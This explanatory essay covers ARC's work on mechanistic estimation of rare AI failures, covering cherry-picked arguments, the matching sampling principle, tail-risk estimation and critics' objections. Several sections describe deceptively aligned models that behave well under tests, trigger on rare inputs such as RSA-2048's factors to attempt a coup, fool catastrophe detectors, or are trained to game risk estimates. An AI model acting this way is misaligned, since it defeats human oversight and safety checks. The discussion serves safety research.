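A proof that a digit is above average has lowered the estimate, because 5 is below average for the larger of two digits. The corrected estimates average exactly 90 over all possible pairs, which removes the upward bias of 1.65 calculated earlier.

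The correction depends on details that the proof doesn't contain. All the estimates below follow from the same proof that the digit is 5.

| How the person chose the digit | Estimate of the sum |
|---|---|
| Picked it without looking at any values | 90.5 |
| Calculated two and submitted the larger | 88.3 |
| Calculated two and submitted the smaller | 93.2 |
| Calculated two and tossed a coin to choose | 90.5 |
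| Calculated ten and submitted the largest | 71.0 |

The estimate depends even on how the selector breaks ties. With the two digits taken from √101 and √102, the estimate in the second row would be 88.5 if the selector always submitted √101 in a tie and 88.0 if they always submitted √102.

The same method works well when somebody shows only the nine high digits, provided the estimator is given the selection rule. If the selector examined all twenty digits and submitted every one that was 5 or more, the other eleven must each be between 0 and 4, with an expected value of 2. The estimate is then 60 + 11 × 2 = 82, which is much closer to the true total of 78 than 109.5 is.

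However, wrongly assuming selection can cause a larger error than the selection itself would. Suppose the estimator treats every proved digit as the larger of two, but the person chose which one to prove at random. If the proved digit is d, the estimator assigns d²/(2d + 1) to the second digit, which actually averages 4.5. The assigned value averages 2.05 over the ten values of d, so the estimate is too low by 2.45 on average. The suspected selection would have made it too high by only 1.65.

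The estimator also needs information about the selector, and a selector who supplies it has a reason to lie. A log of every calculation they made would show whether they had lied, but it would also contain the digits they withheld, so the estimator would not need a model of selection. It needs a model only when there is no such log, which is also when the model is hardest to check.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a way to manage with less information. A seller knows the quality of a product and can either prove it or stay silent. If the buyer assumes that a silent seller has the worst possible product, any seller with a better one gains by revealing its quality, so the buyer learns the truth.

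The digit example can work the same way. Suppose everyone knows that the selector has all twenty digits and wants a high estimate. The estimator can then count every missing digit as 0. Withholding any digit above 0 would lower the estimate, so the selector submits them all, and the estimate is exactly 78. This requires knowing which direction the selector prefers and that the selector has all the digits, but not how the selector would otherwise have chosen among them.

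This fails when the submitter doesn't have all the facts. An honest person who has worked out only the sixth digit of √101 would get an estimate of 5 for the whole sum. Everyone lacks most of the facts about a sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms, so a sceptical estimator would return a figure close to the lowest possible value, whatever the true sum was.

### Charging an argument for its surprises

Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the 2024 paper on iterated expectations, described a safeguard called surprise accounting, which needs no information about the selector. It scores each explanation by adding the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains after the explanation is taken into account. Surprise is measured in bits, with an event of probability 1/2ᵇ counting as b bits, and a lower total is better.

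For example, suppose a circuit has four input bits and returns 1 on all 16 inputs. If we treat the outputs as coin flips, this is 16 bits of surprise. Running the circuit on every input leaves no surprise unexplained, but each of the 16 runs had a 1/2 chance of coming out as it did, so the explanation contains 16 bits. Running it on half the inputs gives an explanation of 8 bits and leaves 8 bits of surprise, so the total is still 16.

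Now suppose someone points out that the last gate computes "or", and that one of its inputs is the negation of the other. One of the two inputs must be 1, so the output is always 1 and is no longer surprising. If the second input was equally likely to come from any of eight places in the circuit, the coincidence in the wiring has a probability of 1/8, which adds 3 bits of surprise, and the total falls from 16 bits to 3.

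Christiano and colleagues proposed a cruder score in 2022, the logarithm of the estimated probability minus the length of the argument. It treats every step as a surprise. They thought this exact form was unreasonable because some steps are more surprising than others, but they did not know how to measure the difference.

We can apply surprise accounting to the digit sum if we already know that it is 78. Each digit had ten possible values, so proving the value of one counts as log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of surprise.

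| Proofs submitted | Surprise in the proofs | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| The first nine digits | 29.9 | 4.6 | 34.5 |
| The nine high digits | 29.9 | 12.9 | 42.8 |
| All twenty digits | 66.4 | 0 | 66.4 |

The nine high digits score worse than the first nine because they make a total of 78 more surprising. The accounting detects the selection only because we knew the answer. Without it, nobody could fill in the third column, and the two sets of nine proofs would score the same. The misleading nine digits also score better than the full calculation, although only the full calculation gives the right sum. This is deliberate, because the aim is to find short explanations, and working out a sum term by term doesn't explain why it has that value. Submitting no proofs scores best, because a total of 78 was never very surprising.

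It also matters how the penalty measures the surprise in an argument. In the earlier trick with the Cramér model, the false conclusion that there are no twin primes between one and two million starts with a probability of about e^(−5,000), or 7,200 bits of surprise. The attacker's property makes this conclusion almost certain, and stating the property formally might take a thousand bits. If the penalty depends only on length, the attacker seems to have explained 7,200 bits with 1,000. But a random set has the property with a probability of only about e^(−5,000), so if the penalty counts that surprise, it is also about 7,200 bits and the argument gains nothing.

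### Blaming the argument or blaming the estimator

A score can guide a search for arguments, but it doesn't change the estimator's output. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues said that surprise accounting would not prevent an estimator from being fooled by cherry-picked arguments. They expect the score to help people find good arguments to submit, because it favours short explanations over long lists of calculations. Someone who wants to mislead the estimator can ignore the score unless the user insists on seeing it.

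This bears on the choice they leave open between marking a one-sided argument as poor and making the estimator correct for it. Marking the argument as poor keeps the estimator simple and can preserve properties such as linearity. But the user gets a wrong estimate with a warning and still needs a better one.

An estimator that corrected for cherry-picking would return about 82 for the nine high digits instead of 109.5. It would have to give up one of the six basic properties, most naturally the rule that a proof about one digit is irrelevant to the others. It would also need an assumption about how often people cherry-pick, because an impartial choice occasionally produces nine high digits too, and then 109.5 is the better estimate.

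## Requiring the estimator to do as well as random sampling

Random sampling protects against cherry-picking without needing an opponent or a model of the selector, because chance decides which cases to examine and nobody can pick them for their effect on the estimate. Averaging N random runs of a program also has a known mean squared error of Var/N, where Var is the variance of a single output. The Alignment Research Center's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* turns this into a standard for heuristic estimators, which should do at least as well as sampling given the same computing time. The matching sampling principle is the belief that some estimator can always do this.

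### The principle and its three conditions

Take a program M_θ that returns a number. M is its architecture, such as the layout of a neural network, and θ is its parameters, such as the network's weights. The program has two inputs, a context c and a random input x. Let Y_c be the average of M_θ(c, x) over all x, with c held fixed. The estimator sees θ and c, and it also receives advice π, which is supplied information about the structure of the computation. The principle then reads:

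- for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that,
- for all parameters θ, there is advice π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that,
- for every tolerance ε > 0, G meets three conditions.

First, G takes at most a constant factor longer than 1/ε² runs of the program. Second, its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than the error of sampling with 1/ε² runs:

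E_c[(G(Y_c | π) − Y_c)²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

A program that outputs 0 or 1 equally often has variance 1/4. With ε = 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs, and the typical error allowed is 0.005.

The third condition is that G must be mechanistic. Sampling meets the other two conditions, so only this one excludes it, but "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator reasons from the program's structure and makes only deductive revisions, so it never assumes that inputs it hasn't tried behave like the ones it has.

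The context c prevents the advice from simply containing the answer, as it could in a version without c. The advice is written before c is chosen at random, and it is too short to list an answer for every context.

Advice can help an estimator keep up with random sampling, but it doesn't always let the estimator do dramatically better, so the principle asks only that it match sampling. The Alignment Research Center considers a circuit with 100 input bits that seems likely to output 1 half the time but actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. If the difference arises because several gates share an input, advice can point this out. It might instead arise because only ten of the bits matter and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Advice can then identify the ten bits, and the estimator can run all the combinations.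 If it has time for only 512, it counts the rest as 1/2, and its expected squared error is about a quarter of sampling's.

### Bad, missing or hostile advice

The matching sampling principle requires only that good advice exist, so an estimator could satisfy it and still return any number when given bad advice. The robustness goal is stronger in this respect, because it requires one argument π to protect the estimate whatever other arguments are given with it. The matching sampling principle also guarantees nothing when advice is missing, unless the program has no parameters θ and so needs no advice.

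Good advice doesn't protect against an adversary who chooses the context either, because the second condition only limits an average over contexts. For outputs of 0 or 1 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is at most 1/40,000. An estimator could therefore be wrong by 1 in up to one context in 40,000, and an adversary could search for those contexts. The Alignment Research Center considers accuracy in every context too strong a requirement, since a context might encode an arbitrary program that the advice can't explain. But Christiano and colleagues rejected their accuracy condition partly because it relied on a similar average.

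The estimator may also be unable to check the advice. Suppose each 1,000-bit θ defines an unrelated random function that maps each of 2²⁰ inputs to +1 or −1. Most of these functions average within about 0.001 of zero, but the highest average among the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions is about 0.036. Someone who finds that function by searching can tell the estimator that it is an extreme case, but has no short proof. An estimator that knows only that the function is random will return 0, and sampling is more accurate than that after about 750 runs.

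The Alignment Research Center accepts that the estimator must trust such advice. The alternative is to require advice that the estimator can verify and to let the estimator run about |θ| times as long, where |θ| is the length of θ. In the example, running about 1,400 times as long is enough to evaluate the function on all 2²⁰ inputs, so it no longer matters how somebody chose the function. For a large neural network, the extra running time would be impractical.

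In a variant of the principle called "train and explain", every training algorithm should have an explaining algorithm that takes about as long to run, has access to the whole training process and produces the advice. The error is then averaged over the random choices made in training as well as over contexts. The variant covers even a training algorithm designed to search for misleading parameters, because the explainer has access to the search. But the user has to know that the advice came from the explainer. Someone who repeats the training until they like the result has in effect used a different training algorithm, and the explainer must have access to every attempt.

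### What a sampling run can catch

A user who doesn't trust the advice can compare the estimate with their own random samples. If all outputs lie between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the average of 10,000 random runs is within about 0.016 of the truth with 99% probability. Suppose the user keeps the estimate if it is within 0.016 of that average, and otherwise uses the average. The final figure is then within about 0.033 of the truth with the same probability, however bad the advice was.

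This limits the damage, but the margin is twice as wide as for the sample average alone. The comparison can reveal that an estimate is bad, but not that a good one is more accurate than sampling.

This requirement would expose some of the earlier attacks. In the sum of 10,000 terms of +1 or −1, submitting every positive term raised the estimate to about 5,000, or 0.5 per term. The average of a hundred randomly chosen terms would almost certainly be within 0.3 of the true average, which is close to 0, so the user would notice the discrepancy. A selector who submitted only 1,000 positive terms would probably escape detection, because the estimate would be off by only about 0.1 per term, even though the total error of about 1,000 is ten standard deviations of the sum.

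Sampling also gives evidence against the false claim that there are at least 10⁷³ twin prime pairs below 2²⁵⁶. There are too many pairs to count, but a computer can test ten million random integers in that range. About 420 of them should begin a twin pair if the accepted estimate is right, compared with more than 860 if the false claim were true.

The comparison fails for very small probabilities. If an event never happens in N random runs, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/N, which is 0.0003 for 10,000 runs. Every estimate below that figure passes the comparison. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. With advice that they are independent, the estimate is 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million runs are enough to obtain it. If the advice is false and two of the conditions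 always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻¹², a million times higher. The user would need about three trillion runs for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once.

The principle's own measure of error has the same weakness. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* gives the example of a lock that opens on a single combination, where guessing that the chance of opening it is 0 gives a tiny squared error. In general, if an event has probability p, always answering 0 gives a squared error of p², while sampling with N runs gives about p/N. Answering 0 therefore does at least as well as sampling until N reaches about 1/p. For the catastrophe with probability 10⁻¹⁸, an estimator that answered 0 without using any information about the program would do at least as well as sampling for up to about 10¹⁸ runs.

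Rare but very large outputs cause a similar problem. If a program returns 10 million once in a million runs and 0 otherwise, its average is 10, but 99% of the time, 10,000 runs will all return 0. A user also can't sample inputs that nobody knows how to produce, such as the factors of a number too large to factor. Some claims, such as the twin prime conjecture, aren't about an average of this kind.

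### Wide random networks

The most detailed evidence for the principle concerns multilayer perceptrons, neural networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of these networks when their weights are random and both weights and inputs are normally distributed. Its estimator applies cumulant propagation to the weights, layer by layer, without running the network on any input.

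They prove that the basic version of their method matches sampling, up to a constant factor, as the width n (the number of units per layer) grows. A faster version takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling, as long as ε² is no larger than about 1/n². For a network 256 units wide, this suggests a speed-up of up to 256 times, although constant factors could change that considerably. The proofs assume a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions (the functions that turn a unit's input into its output). The error is an average over random weights.

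The experiments instead used ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0. The researchers varied the width from 4 to 256 and the number of hidden layers from 2 to 12, and averaged over five random networks for each setting. They used about 17 billion samples to compute the true answers. At width 256, the faster versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 with four. With eight layers, the faster versions did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Tracking more correlations can therefore make this method worse than sampling, even when nobody has selected the correlations to mislead.

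The estimator's accuracy also depends on which correlations it tracks. The covariance between two different units shrinks as the network gets wider, but the variance of a single unit does not. Wu and colleagues therefore gave special treatment to cumulants that include the same unit more than once. When they removed this treatment and a related correction, the error no longer fell as the width increased.

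They also tested rare events by estimating the probability that a value in the last layer exceeded 3. With about the same amount of computation, sampling could use 5,695 runs, so it was of little use for probabilities below about 1 in 5,695. The estimator's relative error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller (about two in a million). It still beat the other methods tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695. A good estimate is most useful for events this rare, because a user with a similar amount of computation couldn't get one by sampling. The researchers could check the estimates only because they had billions of samples.

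These networks were all untrained, and the estimator needed no advice. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

### Products of random factors

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers problems in which the program multiplies many simple factors:

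M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) · … · F(c_k, x).

One such problem is estimating the fraction of inputs that satisfy a logical formula made of k random clauses, each joining three variables with "or". Each factor is 1 if the input satisfies its clause and 0 if it doesn't, so the product is 1 only when the input satisfies every clause. Another is estimating the chance that a random direction lies on the chosen side of each of k random planes. A third is estimating the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones.

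The estimator multiplies in one factor at a time and then simplifies the result to limit its size. The distribution of the remaining factors is known, so the estimator can keep the parts of the result that are most likely to affect the final average. For the formulas and the planes, the method roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors. For permanents of zeros and ones, it falls further short of sampling.

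An adversary can choose the formula rather than draw it at random. An estimator that treated 100 clauses as unrelated would put the fraction of satisfying inputs at (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. If the adversary writes the same clause 100 times, the true fraction is 7/8, and a few random runs will expose the mistake. But the adversary can also include eight clauses on the same three variables, one for each way of negating them. Every input then makes one of those clauses false, so the true fraction is 0, and it would take about two million runs without a success to cast serious doubt on the estimate. Advice pointing out the eight clauses would fix the estimate immediately.

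### A stronger conjecture and its counterexample

Researchers at ARC hoped to replace the undefined word "mechanistic" with a purely mathematical test. They conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always do strictly better than sampling, in the sense that its cumulative squared error is finite. We can see why sampling fails this test by adding up its squared errors for 1, 2, 3 and more runs:

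Var × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …).

After a million terms, the total is about 14 times the variance, and it grows without limit. The total stays finite only if the estimator's error shrinks slightly faster than 1/N, which corresponds to a logarithmic speed-up. If such an estimator always existed, researchers or AI systems might have found mechanistic estimators just by searching for ones that passed the test.

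*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conjecture holds for several problems. It gives estimators with finite cumulative squared error for the fraction of inputs that satisfy a random formula of the kind described above, with any fixed number of variables per clause. It also gives such estimators for contractions of random tensors, which are sums of products of entries from random multidimensional arrays. Another estimator, for the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations, works even in the worst case.

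However, the researchers consider the main conjecture very likely false in general. After they had worked on the subject for about six months, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. It refutes a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator consults a random function. To refute the main conjecture, which concerns ordinary computing time, they may also need to assume that some problem is hard to compute.

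Hilton and colleagues say that the counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which never required an estimator to beat sampling, and makes them only slightly less confident in it. However, they are less hopeful of finding a simple formal substitute for "mechanistic". The proposed test had another flaw, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points evenly, often pass it without being mechanistic. The principle remains an unproved conjecture with one informal condition, that the estimator be mechanistic, which users have no formal way to check.

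### Problems that somebody has chosen

*Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of notes on ARC's programme, distinguishes random problems, worst-case problems with the best possible advice, and trained networks with advice learned during training. Most of the results so far concern random problems. For each result, the table shows what an adversary could choose without invalidating the guarantee.

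| Problem | What an adversary may choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wide networks with random weights | Nothing | Beats sampling if the network is wide enough for its depth |
| Random planes and random formulas | Nothing | Roughly matches or beats sampling |
| Permanents of random zeros and ones | Nothing | Behind sampling |
| Certain products with random signs | The sizes of the coefficients, but not their signs | Roughly matches or beats sampling |
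| Covariance of a chain of linear operations | The operations | Finite cumulative squared error |
| Two-layer network with a random first layer | The weights of the second layer | Unfinished |

The clearest worst-case success is for a chain of linear operations, which lacks the nonlinear steps that make neural networks hard to analyse. For the two-layer network, which has those steps, the Alignment Research Center does not expect cumulant propagation to work, because the method drops high-order cumulants and an adversary can choose second-layer weights that make them the largest. The researchers instead supply a detailed description of the network's function as advice. In 2025 they had no efficient way to turn that description into an estimate unless the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

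In a 2026 post on ARC's research, a researcher speaking for himself and not for the organisation says that he and his colleagues don't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which advice has to convey structure. He also describes an obstacle that better analysis of a finished network may not overcome. Most cryptographers believe that one can rewrite a program so that no efficient reader learns anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If an adversary disguised a network's weights in this way, an estimator given only the weights would have nothing useful to analyse.

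ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. Wu and colleagues likewise expect that estimating the behaviour of an adversarially chosen network will require access to the process that selected it. A user who receives a network from an untrusted source would need the training record for the same reason they would need a log of every digit a selector had calculated. They would also find it just as hard to tell whether the record was complete.

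## Deciding whether an estimate can support a safety claim

ARC wants records of training because it hopes to estimate how often an AI model would fail catastrophically when the failure is too rare to appear in tests. A developer could then cite the estimate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Anyone reviewing the safety case has to work out how selection could have affected the estimate and whether anything would have revealed that effect.

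### Failures too rare to appear in samples

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (Alignment Research Center, 2024) uses the running example of an AI engineering assistant M, which reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A catastrophe detector C returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x comes from a stated distribution. The developer can use C during training, but running it on every later suggestion would take too many resources, so they can't rely on it to block the harmful ones.

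Developers usually look for such failures with a red team, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and then train the model further on what the team finds. This does not address failures the team can't find, and a deceptively aligned model, one that pretends to be harmless until it can do damage, would try to behave well whenever it suspected a test. The Alignment Research Center argues that even this model would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. If it did so once in a trillion inputs, no red team would see it, but an estimator that analysed the model's structure might still detect the possibility.

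Such small probabilities matter because people query models billions of times a day, so even rare worst-case behaviour will occur, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At a billion queries a day, a failure with probability 10⁻⁸ happens about ten times a day, and one with probability 10⁻¹² about once every three years.

An estimate this small often comes from multiplying the probabilities of separate conditions, as in the earlier example that gave 10⁻¹⁸, so its credibility depends on the claim that the conditions are independent.

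### From a training run to a safer model

In ARC's 2026 post, the researcher Michael Winer describes the pipeline he and his colleagues hope to build:

1. Monitor training and detect structure as the model acquires it.
2. Turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Use the estimator, along with a description of the inputs, to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure.
4. Optimise the model against the estimate until the estimate is acceptably small.

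Winer would also trust samples of the inputs but not samples of the model's behaviour, because training has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. Nobody has optimised the world this way, except people who plant misleading examples in training data. Researchers can therefore learn from samples how often users ask for help with homework, but they shouldn't conclude from a model's good behaviour on samples that it will behave well elsewhere.

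Selection can enter this pipeline at several points. Someone has to decide which structure to look for and when to stop looking. If a search program scores better for advice that lowers the estimate, it will favour that advice whether or not the model is safe. A developer who wants to release the model has the same incentive, and can stop looking for correlations once the estimate is low enough. A deceptively aligned model would also gain from a low estimate, and might be able to influence its own training.

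The last step applies the most pressure because it changes the model itself in whatever way lowers the estimate. To counter this, the Alignment Research Center proposes searching for input distributions that make the failure probability as high as possible while training the model to make it low. But the search and the training rely on the same estimates. If the estimator misses a failure on every distribution, the search gets no signal that would lead it to that failure.

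### Forty conditions

Suppose a model fails exactly when 40 conditions all hold, each with probability 1/2. If no argument links the conditions, the presumption of independence gives a failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹². But if the conditions actually fall into four independent groups of ten, and those in each group either all hold or all don't, the true failure probability is 1/16.

As in the earlier example with twenty conditions, proving that two conditions are identical doubles the estimate. Linking the ten conditions in a group takes nine such proofs, so doing this for all four groups takes 36.

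| Proofs submitted | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 2⁻⁴⁰, about 10⁻¹² |
| All nine for one group | 2⁻³¹, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| All 18 for two groups | 2⁻²², about 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| All 27 for three groups | 2⁻¹³, about 0.0001 |
| All 36 | 2⁻⁴, or 0.0625 |

A developer who submits 27 of the proofs will look forthcoming, because each one raised the estimate. The final estimate is still 512 times too low. All 27 proofs are correct, but none of them links the last ten conditions, so an estimator that presumes independence treats those conditions as unrelated.

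Ordinary sampling exposes this. If the true probability is 1/16, a hundred random runs should include about six failures, and the chance of seeing none is below 0.2%. A reviewer could run this check in an afternoon and reject every estimate in the table except the last.

Now change the hidden structure. Let 39 of the conditions form 13 groups of three, and in each group let A and B be independent while C holds exactly when A and B agree. Whenever A and B both hold, C holds automatically, so all three hold with probability 1/4 instead of 1/8. Including the one condition left over, the true probability of failure is

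(1/4)¹³ × 1/2 = 2⁻²⁷ ≈ 0.7 × 10⁻⁸.

A failure probability of 2⁻²⁷ is 8,192 times the estimate of 2⁻⁴⁰, but a million random runs would still have less than a 1% chance of producing a failure. A million clean runs are therefore almost equally likely under either probability. The reviewer would need about 400 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at 2⁻²⁷. With a billion uses daily, the system would fail about seven times a day at 2⁻²⁷, compared with about once every three years at 2⁻⁴⁰.

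A reviewer who can observe the conditions themselves can do much better. Two independent conditions have about a one-in-a-billion chance of agreeing on 30 random runs in a row, and 40 conditions form only 780 pairs, so 30 runs would almost certainly identify the four groups of ten. Comparing pairs would not reveal the groups of three, because any two of A, B and C are independent. Testing all 9,880 possible sets of three would find them, but other relations can involve many more conditions, and a large neural network has far more than 40 quantities to compare.

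A mechanistic estimator isn't allowed to infer correlations from samples, but a reviewer can use samples to look for correlations that the estimate ignores. If the reviewer finds one, they can ask for the missing argument.

### Making the failure more common

Importance sampling can sometimes check much smaller probabilities. It changes the distribution of inputs to make failures more common, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. In the example with groups of three, suppose each A, each B and the leftover condition depends on its own random input bit, so that the model fails when 27 bits all equal 1. If the reviewer sets each bit to 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, about 6% of runs fail. Each failure then has a weight of

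(0.5/0.9)²⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁷.

A thousand runs should produce about 58 failures, which gives an estimate of 58 × 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ / 1,000, or about 0.75 × 10⁻⁸, close to the true probability. Even 400 million ordinary runs would barely be enough to get the estimate that a thousand well-chosen runs can give. The method works here because the reviewer knows which way to shift the inputs.

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which tries to predict rare outputs from the network's internal values. Both methods estimate the probability that a language model's top choice for the next token is one particular, rarely chosen token. Activation extrapolation had not beaten importance sampling when the Alignment Research Center described its approach in 2024. It did beat naive sampling, according to the summary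 of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025). This ranking is mildly good news for a reviewer, because importance sampling produces actual failures that people can inspect and does not rely on anyone's list of arguments.

### Why training finds the estimator's mistakes

The 40 conditions could arise without any dishonesty. Suppose a model fails when four independent conditions hold, so that the estimate and the true probability of failure are both 1/16, and training can add a further condition for failure. A new condition that is independent of the others halves both the true probability and the estimate, but a disguised copy of an existing condition halves only the estimate.

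Training against the estimate gives both changes the same reward. If copies are easier to create, training will tend to create them. After 36 copies, the estimate is 2⁻⁴⁰, but the model still fails one time in 16. The estimator was exactly right about the original model, but it became wrong during training because adding copies was an easier way to lower the estimate than making the model safe.

The same thing happens if a developer merely picks the best of many models. Measure probabilities in powers of ten, and suppose that the true failure probabilities of 1,000 models have a standard deviation of one power of ten. Let the estimator's errors have a standard deviation of two, average zero, and be independent of the true values. If both are normally distributed, the estimates have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. The lowest of 1,000 normal values is typically about 3.24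 standard deviations below average, so the lowest estimate is

3.24 × 2.24 ≈ 7.2

powers of ten below average. Four fifths of the variance comes from the errors, so on average about 5.8 of these powers of ten are error and only 1.4 are real. The chosen model looks about 18 million times safer than a typical one and is about 28 times safer. Over the whole set of models the errors averaged zero, and nobody tried to mislead anyone.

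Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, selects much more strongly than a choice among 1,000 models, because every step moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the target. A measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise for it, which is often called Goodhart's law. David Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) raises this as one of the main dangers of training against estimated failure probabilities.

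Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, distinguishes an estimate that someone treats as a real probability, for example in a safety case, from a number that training tries to reduce. He thinks reducing the number could be valuable even if it is inaccurate, because this might remove failures that no red team could find. But a developer who trains a model to reduce an estimate can't use that estimate as evidence that the training worked. Holding back a different estimator for the final check would help only if its errors were different. One that also failed to account for copied conditions would give the same 2⁻⁴⁰.

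The Alignment Research Center argues that the estimates don't have to be very accurate. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a harmless model is extremely unlikely to take one by accident, while a deceptive model sometimes takes one deliberately. An estimator might distinguish the two even if its figures were wrong by a large factor. This is a reasonable argument for using the estimates to compare models, provided that training hasn't already removed whatever the estimator could detect. It doesn't justify telling the public that the chance of failure is one in a trillion.

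### Matolcsi's objections

The Alignment Research Center's page *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends three posts by Matolcsi, a critic of the center, to anyone who wants to understand the objections to its plans.

One objection concerns correlations that lie outside the model. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. Treating them as independent gives

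(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹².

If the three properties always appeared together, the probability would be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true probability is presumably between these two figures, or even below the estimate that assumes independence if the properties tend to exclude one another. Analyzing the model's weights cannot settle this, because it depends on what people write.

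According to Matolcsi, ARC holds that the estimator needs to know about such correlations only as well as the model does. If the model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, its weights should contain that fact, and the explanation should include it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable for catching a model that plans its failures, but doubts that it helps with ordinary misbehaviour, because a model that occasionally goes wrong probably has no information about how often it will do so. He also says that he tried for a year to understand the phrase "what the model knows" in this context and still can't explain it. If it means the probability a scheming model assigns to its own signal to act, extracting that probability is the old problem of getting a model to reveal what it believes, and estimating rare events adds little.

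He also describes an example due to Paul Christiano, in which the problem lies in the distribution of inputs. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody is known to have found. A deceptive model could behave well until it sees a prompt containing the two factors, which it can verify by multiplying them, and then attempt a coup. Any distribution of inputs that people can write down today gives the correct factors a probability far below one in a trillion. Even a perfect estimator would therefore give a negligible probability of a coup, and training the model to lower that estimate would have no noticeable effect on the plan. Importance sampling fails too, because nobody knows how to make the correct factors more likely to appear.

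The Alignment Research Center acknowledges the problem and says that the method must allow for distributions that nobody can sample from. Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution. The example shows reviewers that an estimate can be accurate for its stated inputs and still give no information about what happens when someone factors the number.

Matolcsi's biggest worry is that the method may never work on realistic questions. He asks how anyone could estimate the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least a hundred words and ends with a threat to kill the user. A story can reach that ending in too many different ways. When he wrote, he could point to only two results, a method that did worse than importance sampling and a theorem about a toy setting. The later success with wide random networks weakens his criticism of the evidence, but those networks were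 untrained, so they had no learned behaviour of the kind he asks about.

A capable model might also fool the catastrophe detector. The Alignment Research Center hopes to counter this by also training against cases in which the detector reports no catastrophe for an unusual reason. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi objects that this could raise false alarms and miss real betrayals. An AI system guarding a diamond might trigger an alarm whenever a burglar brought a new type of drill, because the system would have to protect the diamond in a new way. A scheming model might betray its users for the same reason it behaved well in training, which was to gain power, so the betrayal would not register as unusual. Winer concedes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture and says that the work is mostly on hold.

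### Does the missing argument always exist?

ARC believes that some argument could always reveal a hidden correlation. It bases this belief on a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) gives a formal version. It concerns reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of this kind. If C behaves like a random function, each has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so the probability that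 none does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and we'd expect about a thousand of their outputs to end in ten zeros too. The chance that none do is e^(−1,024). A circuit can still have the property for a good reason, such as flipping every bit, which turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier V, which reads the circuit and an advice string π, meets two conditions:

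- for every circuit with property P, there is a π of polynomial length that V accepts;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no π that V accepts.

If we read P(C) as "this system never fails", the conjecture implies that every system with this surprising kind of safety has a reasonably short explanation. It doesn't imply that anyone can find the explanation, and an accepted explanation doesn't prove that the system is safe. For example, a circuit might leave its first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ cases then matter, so the property holds by chance with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept some advice for each circuit in that 37%. The Alignment Research Center expects the observation about the first n bits to be enough, but that observation is equally true of the other 63%, for which the property fails.

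The 99% also refers to random circuits, so it gives no guarantee about a circuit that someone builds to deceive V. Raising the figure to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every circuit that never returns 1 has a short proof of that fact. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP. The Alignment Research Center says that if the original conjecture were false, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

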